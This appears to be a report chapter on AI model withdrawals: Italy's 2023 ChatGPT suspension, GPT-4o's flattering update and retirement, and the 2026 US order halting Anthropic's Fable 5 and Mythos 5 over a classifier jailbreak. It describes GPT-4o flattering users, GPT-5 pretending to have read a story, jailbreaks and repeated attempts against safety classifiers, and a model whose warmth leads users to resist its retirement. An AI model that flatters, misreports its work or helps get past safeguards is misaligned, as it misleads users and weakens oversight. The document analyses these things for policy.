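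Governments also find it hard to be strict with a company they want to succeed. Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Boeing is one of the country's biggest exporters, and AviationPros reports that China agreed to buy 200 of its aircraft during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. When the FAA approved the MAX 10 that October, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called it "a major win for American manufacturing", according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). An official responsible for safety probably shouldn't celebrate an approval as a win for the manufacturer. Still, political support evidently didn't get the aircraft through quickly. The approval came years late, and Boeing, which had once planned to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023, now expects to do so in 2027.

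A regulator's power also depends on its funding. Congress tends to grant new powers soon after a disaster, when everyone is paying attention, but the agency needs staff to use them every year after that. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one NHTSA employee did the first reading of nearly all complaints from the public, about 300 a day. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had about a minute and a half for each complaint.

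## Earlier AI withdrawals: ChatGPT in Italy and GPT-4o

In 2023 a company could offer a chatbot in Italy without the country's permission, but it needed a legal basis for handling Italians' personal data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used that requirement to restrict ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, and Italians lost access for four weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI removed a popular model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then brought it back within days because users protested. The Italian case shows what happened when people lost a tool they used for work. Many of the GPT-4o protesters had a newer model but missed the old one's manner.

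### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. The fault lasted about nine hours, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an urgent investigation, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT until the investigation was over.

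*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the Garante's findings. OpenAI hadn't told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and had no way of checking users' ages, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13.

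The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, so users got no notice. It didn't ban ChatGPT by name, but a chatbot can hardly work without processing what people type, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported.

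OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later the authority set out its conditions of return. Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, of which OpenAI had to complete seven by 30 April to get the order suspended:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models
- let people object to the use of data about them that came from third parties
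- let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible
- show the privacy notice to every user in Italy
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to that training
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were minors

The other two could wait until after ChatGPT returned. They were a media campaign, due by 15 May, and a plan for proper age verification, due by 31 May.

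Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April and said it had met the conditions. The return was quick because the conditions mostly concerned notices, forms and the sign-up process. OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model or show that it had stopped making false statements about people. The age check was weak, since a child could enter a false date of birth. But within two weeks of the order, the Garante had told OpenAI exactly what to do, whereas Boeing and the airlines got no such list when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

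### What programmers did without ChatGPT

The ban gave economists a natural experiment because it came without warning, applied to one country and had nothing to do with the state of the economy. Researchers could measure how Italians' work changed when the ban began and subtract the change in similar countries over the same days. This isolates the effect of the ban if work in Italy and in those countries would otherwise have changed in the same way.

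Most of this research used GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, because it records the time of every public action. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 Italian users with 6,400 in Austria and France. In the first two business days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. The effect then disappeared. The study found no effect among users who listed no organisation.

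The 50% drop is small in absolute terms because releases are rare and the Italian group with an affiliation had fewer than 1,000 people. At the usual rate, they would have recorded a release on about 46 person-days over those two days, so the estimated drop is roughly 23 person-days. The broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

The two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output. Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (mark a bug report or request as dealt with), but this result was only weakly significant after the economists allowed for the number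 of outcomes they had tested.

Less experienced Italian users, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to fix. That is plausible for the models of early 2023, but today's models write much better code, so the result is a poor guide to what a ban would do now.

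Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by studying a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Their data covered 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing ChatGPT cut developers' productivity, measured by new projects, saved code changes and proposals to add code, by 6.4%. Their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT.

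The longer study is probably the better guide to a month without a model, because a programmer can put off a difficult task for four days more easily than for four weeks. But over a longer window, other differences between the countries, such as public holidays, are more likely to affect the result. The 6.4% average includes developers who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the Italian developers relied on it, their output would have had to fall by about 26% to produce that average, which is a large drop for a chatbot that had been public for only four months.

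### Ways around the ban

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian interest in VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on Google's search index on the first working day of the ban, and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, and many employers forbid VPNs. Still, the timing fits the two economists' original explanation that programmers lost a couple of days finding a way around the block.

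Programmers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant that used OpenAI's technology and kept working throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's chatbot Bard as another alternative, but that seems to be a mistake, since Bertomeu and colleagues point out that Google didn't launch it in the European Union until July.

Because people could get around the ban in these ways, the GitHub studies measure the effect of a partial ban. A VPN helps when an AI company blocks one country, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for all its customers. The studies also cover people writing public code, who could usually do the work themselves. They provide little evidence of how a withdrawal would affect a company whose product sends thousands of requests to a model every hour.

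### Share prices and analysts

To measure the ban's effect on the stock market, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues paired 228 Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and Britain of similar size and profitability in the same industries. Shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, did about 9% worse during the ban than expected from the comparison. Small and young companies also did worse than large and old ones, perhaps because they had more to gain from a cheap tool. Italian share prices as a whole didn't change significantly.

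Lost work can't explain a 9% fall. If investors value a company at 15 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would take only about 0.6% off its value, and no company lost that much because its staff couldn't use a chatbot. Investors may have feared years of restrictions on AI in Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the exposed shares didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But the lack of a recovery could also mean that something else had pushed them down. The calculation gives large companies more weight, so bad news at a few of them would have had a big effect.

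Their results on financial analysts are more convincing, because they could compare analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same company. The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts during the ban. The version published two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also found that forecasts became less accurate. It used AI-text detectors to show that Italian analysts had cut back on AI, which the GitHub studies couldn't show for programmers.

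### A fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month publicity campaign. It accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 breach, training models without a legal basis, not informing people adequately, not checking users' ages, and not running the media campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023.

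A judge annulled the whole decision in March 2026 because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under EU privacy law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began the proceedings that led to the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this, holding that because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should have handed the case to Ireland. The judge didn't examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

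The ruling concerned only the 2024 penalty, not the 2023 suspension. The judge noted that national authorities may still take temporary measures in urgent cases, even when another country's regulator has the lead. A European regulator could therefore find it easier to suspend an AI service for a few weeks than to punish the company afterwards. Cross-Border Data Forum, which publishes analysis of data law, argues that the suspension worked because OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. The threat of staying shut out of a large market probably influenced OpenAI more than the fine, which it never had to pay.

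### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became ChatGPT's standard model. An update on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their bad ideas and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage. On 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

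In its public account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra signal in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened another that had kept flattery in check. The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, none of which specifically measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the test and trial results looked good.

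The GPT-4o update was easy to withdraw. It had been in use for only a few days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it. OpenAI also had a recent version to go back to, as Airbus did with the A320, but didn't need mechanics to install it.

### GPT-4o disappears and comes back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but most people used the app. Users objected loudly, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, while those on the free plan had to use GPT-5.

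*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) sorted 1,482 posts from protesters by the kind of dependence they expressed. In 402 of them, or 27%, the writer was attached to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one. Of those posts, 93 also described depending on it for work.

People who used GPT-4o for work said they had spent a long time learning its quirks, refining their prompts and building routines around its answers. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers in particular thought they should be able to choose their own tools.

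Users who were attached to GPT-4o described its withdrawal as a loss. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who called the old model "like a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning. Other users complained about both the new model's manner and its quality. One Reddit user, quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), had valued GPT-4o's sharp criticism of fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't.

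*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. This fits some of the posts, but it is unfair to people who had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it overnight. Some of the anger was also about how OpenAI had behaved. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed a much larger set of about 57,000 posts and found that many dealt with the company's conduct, including how much notice it gave and whether the replacement was ready.

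All these posts come from people who cared enough to write, so we can't infer from them what share of GPT-4o's users were attached to it. We also can't tell from them whether losing the model harmed anyone's health, or for how long.

### The final retirement

After the protest, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement of GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

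Fifteen days' notice is not much for somebody who has organised their work or their evenings around a model. Later that year, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for another model, o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many would have liked to keep the model, because only paying customers could select it. But most of those customers evidently moved to newer models when they had six months to do so.

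OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it and better models were available. By then, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to their relatives' suicides. If the model was dangerous to vulnerable people, the users most attached to it may have been among those who would benefit most from its removal, but also among those most at risk if it was removed suddenly.

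### Why the manner was harder to replace

A programmer can give the old and new models the same task and see whether the code runs. If the new model can do the task, there is little reason to miss the old one. Switching still takes effort, since prompts tuned to one model may work badly on another, but only until the user adjusts. Rival companies also sell similar tools. The Italian programmers needed code written and explained, and Copilot or their own skill could do at least part of that.

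Someone who values a model's manner has no equivalent test. GPT-5 could be better at mathematics and make fewer mistakes, yet still not sound like the model that person had talked to every night. OpenAI tried to meet this need by making GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 friendlier and adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes may have satisfied many people, but others may have given up, and the usage figures can't separate the two groups.

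It may also be impossible to repair such a model without removing what its users like. A Philips breathing machine with safer foam was a full replacement for the old one, because the foam was not part of what patients wanted from it. GPT-4o's warmth is harder to separate from its tendency to agree with people. If a developer makes a model less flattering for safety reasons, some users will find it colder and ask for the old one back.

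A longer notice period would help both groups. People who use a model for work could test a replacement while the old model was still running, and attached users could reduce their reliance gradually. An emergency withdrawal leaves no time for either. Attachment can also make a withdrawal harder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. In August 2025, attached users helped to reverse a company's withdrawal of a model within days, and they would probably put similar pressure on a regulator.

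## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. It had much less choice than OpenAI, which withdrew GPT-4o voluntarily and could reverse that decision when customers complained. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days, while some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials disclosed little of their evidence, so much of the public record comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

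### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. Fable 5, which was for the general public, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers. These safeguards mattered because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

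On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued with officials in a series of calls. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

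The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off all users, including Americans.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give a list of trusted US organisations access to Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

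### How serious was the bypass?

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's case on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government issued the order "reluctantly". Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

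Lutnick's letter instead emphasized the risk that foreign military intelligence services, in countries such as China and Russia, might obtain the models. He offered no evidence that any had. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the site couldn't establish why they thought so. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

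Anthropic responded on the evening of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described the bypass as narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviours. The company said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

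After two more weeks of investigation, Anthropic published a fuller account that was slightly less favourable to itself. Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

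If that is right, the order did nothing to keep this particular capability from a foreign intelligence service. The comparison is the best public evidence on the question, though outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat it. It also covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to get out of the model, not how far a skilled attacker could have pushed the same technique against more difficult software, which may well have worried officials.

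Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate the flaw, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing unit. Anthropic says that CAISI has tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have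 a flaw, but CAISI's reported view doesn't sound like grounds for an emergency shutdown.

The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had never told it of a national security threat before. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which a White House official said the order came "after begging them for hours". Both accounts could be true if a long argument ended in a short deadline. Anthropic didn't address the charge that Amodei refused to fix the flaw in its two posts. He evidently thought there was little to fix, and he may have misjudged how the refusal would look to officials who believed they had proof.

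Even if the government's account is right, Anthropic could have blocked nearly all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 for a couple of weeks while it worked on the flaw, and left the model running for everything else. That would have annoyed programmers, but far less than losing the model. Neither side mentions such an offer in its public account.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law mostly covers goods that cross a border and technical knowledge shared with foreigners. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick could therefore use an export order to stop Anthropic's foreign engineers in California from working on the company's model.

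He did it with an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Mayer Brown explains the two legal grounds for the letter in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries.

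The hardest problem for the government is saying what Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three possibilities:

- **The parameters.** These are the clearest example of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when somebody uses the model. A control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly any customers.
- **Dangerous answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might count. A recipe for soup would not.
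- **Any use of the model.** This is what the order covered, and it has the weakest legal support.

The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when the order came out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The bill isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes act to clarify what a law already covers. But together with the opinions, it makes the government's position look difficult to defend in court.

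The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick described. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but he applied the licence requirement to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could fairly reply that a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade, because people can hide their country online, as Italians did when they used VPNs to get around their own ban in 2023. But a determined intelligence service could also evade a worldwide requirement by finding an American to use the model for it.

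Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, and that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. If so, the government's legal theory might not be tested in court before a Commerce Secretary next relies on it.

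### Who lost access

Everyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 lost access at once, with no notice. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, its strongest remaining general model, which left users far better off than a patient who loses their only breathing machine. The disruption was probably fairly small, both because of these alternatives and because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too little time for most people to build much on it. That makes Legion's claim that the model was integral to its platform a bit surprising.

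Some companies were still unprepared. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, explains that affected businesses had to find every connection to Fable 5, send those requests elsewhere and check that no supplier was still routing them to a suspended model. The connections might be in sales software, coding tools or automated agents, and some systems switch to the newest model automatically. Switching to Opus 4.8 could also require new tests or a review of promises made to customers. This routine work would have been difficult on a Friday night for a firm that did not know which model its software was using.

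Security staff had a stronger complaint because they wanted the ability that the government feared. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the ban hampered efforts to stop digital attacks, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). Defenders who lose a tool for finding flaws fix fewer of them, while attackers can keep using the tools they already have. The size of this effect depends on how much better Mythos 5 was than the remaining models, which the letter can't establish.

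Allied governments lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Mythos 5 was three days old, so they must mostly have been using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the preview may have stayed available to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. This and the ban on Anthropic's own foreign staff kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards from working on them.

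The political reaction abroad was out of proportion to the practical loss. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" and said that a country dependent on others for its technology could find itself unplugged overnight. He was right about the dependence, though three days of access to Fable 5 had added little to it. A government deciding whether to run a hospital system on an American model now has to consider that Washington may switch the model off without explaining why.

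Nobody seems to have measured the losses from the shutdown. Economists could compare Italy with other countries during its ChatGPT ban, but in June 2026 every country lost the models on the same evening, and only three days of earlier use could serve as a baseline. A researcher could perhaps compare firms that adopted Fable 5 immediately with firms that didn't, but the two groups probably differed in other ways.

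The only figure in circulation comes from five Democratic senators, who wrote to the administration in August that the share price of a competing Chinese AI lab had roughly doubled after the suspension (U.S. Senate, 2026). They took this as a sign that customers would turn to Chinese models. The rise is weak evidence that any customer switched, because AI shares move a lot for many reasons and the senators didn't say how long it took. The lab may still have gained from Anthropic's trouble.

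### The conditions of return

The 26 June letter restored Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, first. More than 100 US companies and institutions, including government agencies, could use it again, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Starting with these organisations was sensible because Anthropic knew them, they ran important systems, and they needed the model for defence. The approach resembles the approved list that O'Brien and two colleagues proposed in 2023, except that the government had to agree to the names. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, called it "a practical interim step" in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* (2026), but said it left open how companies could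 release new models widely.

To repair Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. In effect, Anthropic rolls back to an older model only for blocked requests, so most users keep Fable 5 for most of their work.

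The 99% figure has two limitations. The first is that an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic replies that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring could catch somebody making the same suspicious request 100 times. The second, bigger limitation is that the figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence about new ones, which Anthropic itself expects people to find.

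The repair also made Fable 5 a worse product. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small bypass would reach only harmless material. The new classifier blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic did not say how often these false alarms occur, which matters because a classifier can easily block 99% of attacks if it also blocks half of all other requests. After the model's return, users complained that coding was more restricted and that answers to basic biology questions were blocked, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in a newsletter whose founder sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

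In the letter that lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", and to report malicious activity (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research.

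These terms go well beyond the flaw that Amazon found. That has a precedent, since Takata had to accept five years of independent monitoring to settle a dispute over airbags. But Takata signed a detailed public order, whereas Anthropic's commitments are vague enough that the company could think it had kept them and the government could think it hadn't. It is also unclear how much the classifier contributed to the decision to lift the controls, compared with the commitments or the political pressure to end the dispute.

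### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Sacks could call it a cyber weapon and Anthropic could call it minor without either breaking any standard. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
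|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | Even experts work significantly faster with it |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

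The first two criteria measure how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and the last two measure how soon somebody is likely to use it. They are similar to severity and likelihood in an FDA hazard evaluation. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain, because much weaker models could do the same things, and probably low on breadth. Public accounts give too little detail to score the last two criteria with confidence.

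The scale would have improved the argument in June by focusing both sides on specifics. Officials who disagreed with Anthropic about capability gain could have tested the same software with and without Fable 5. But the proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine the scores. A simple average would be a mistake, because a jailbreak that let a few experts disable a power grid would be an emergency even if it were narrow and hard to find. The draft also doesn't specify what score would justify withdrawing a model. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises only to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity.

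The companies drafting the scale all sell AI models or access to them, so they have a reason to set a high bar for withdrawal. Their criteria may still be sound, and nobody else has offered better ones, but somebody independent should do the scoring when a lot of money depends on it.

### The Pentagon's six-month phase-out

The government had already tried to get rid of Anthropic's models once that year, for different reasons and with much more notice. The facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying its models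 were not reliable enough for such work and existing law did not account for surveillance by AI.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products immediately, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

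The Pentagon, which depended on Claude more than most agencies, got six months to replace it. Its chief information officer later told units to remove the products within 180 days. Other agencies acted immediately. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's announcement. Three days later, the health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency should do before it bans a product.

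The six-month delay is hard to reconcile with the stated danger. Leaving Anthropic's software in the military's systems for half a year was reckless if the company might have sabotaged them, and if it was safe to leave the software there, the designation was unnecessary. Removing a tool during military operations could also be dangerous, which might justify some delay, but officials didn't show that they had weighed the two risks.

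Pentagon officials first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it couldn't do either. The copies it had supplied ran on systems it couldn't reach, so it also couldn't see the prompts. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

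Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, six months to the day after Trump's announcement. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had applied the supply chain law beyond its meaning. She noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract. She decided to set the designation aside and issue a permanent injunction, though the Pentagon may still choose another supplier. A temporary injunction had already blocked the measures for more than five months, so the phase-out was never completed.

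Many people saw the June order as a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth encouraged that view by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, while Sacks denied any connection. The ruling on the earlier dispute makes the suspicion more reasonable, but there are good reasons to think officials were at least partly sincere in issuing the June order. They acted after a report from an outside company and spent hours trying to get a voluntary fix, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only company officials were concerned about.

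### The argument over process

Kessler defended the lack of wider review. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but he told the House committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. Speed is the best argument for such letters. If a jailbreak really gave anyone in the world the skills of an expert hacker, a month of consultation could be disastrous, and a government should be able to act overnight.

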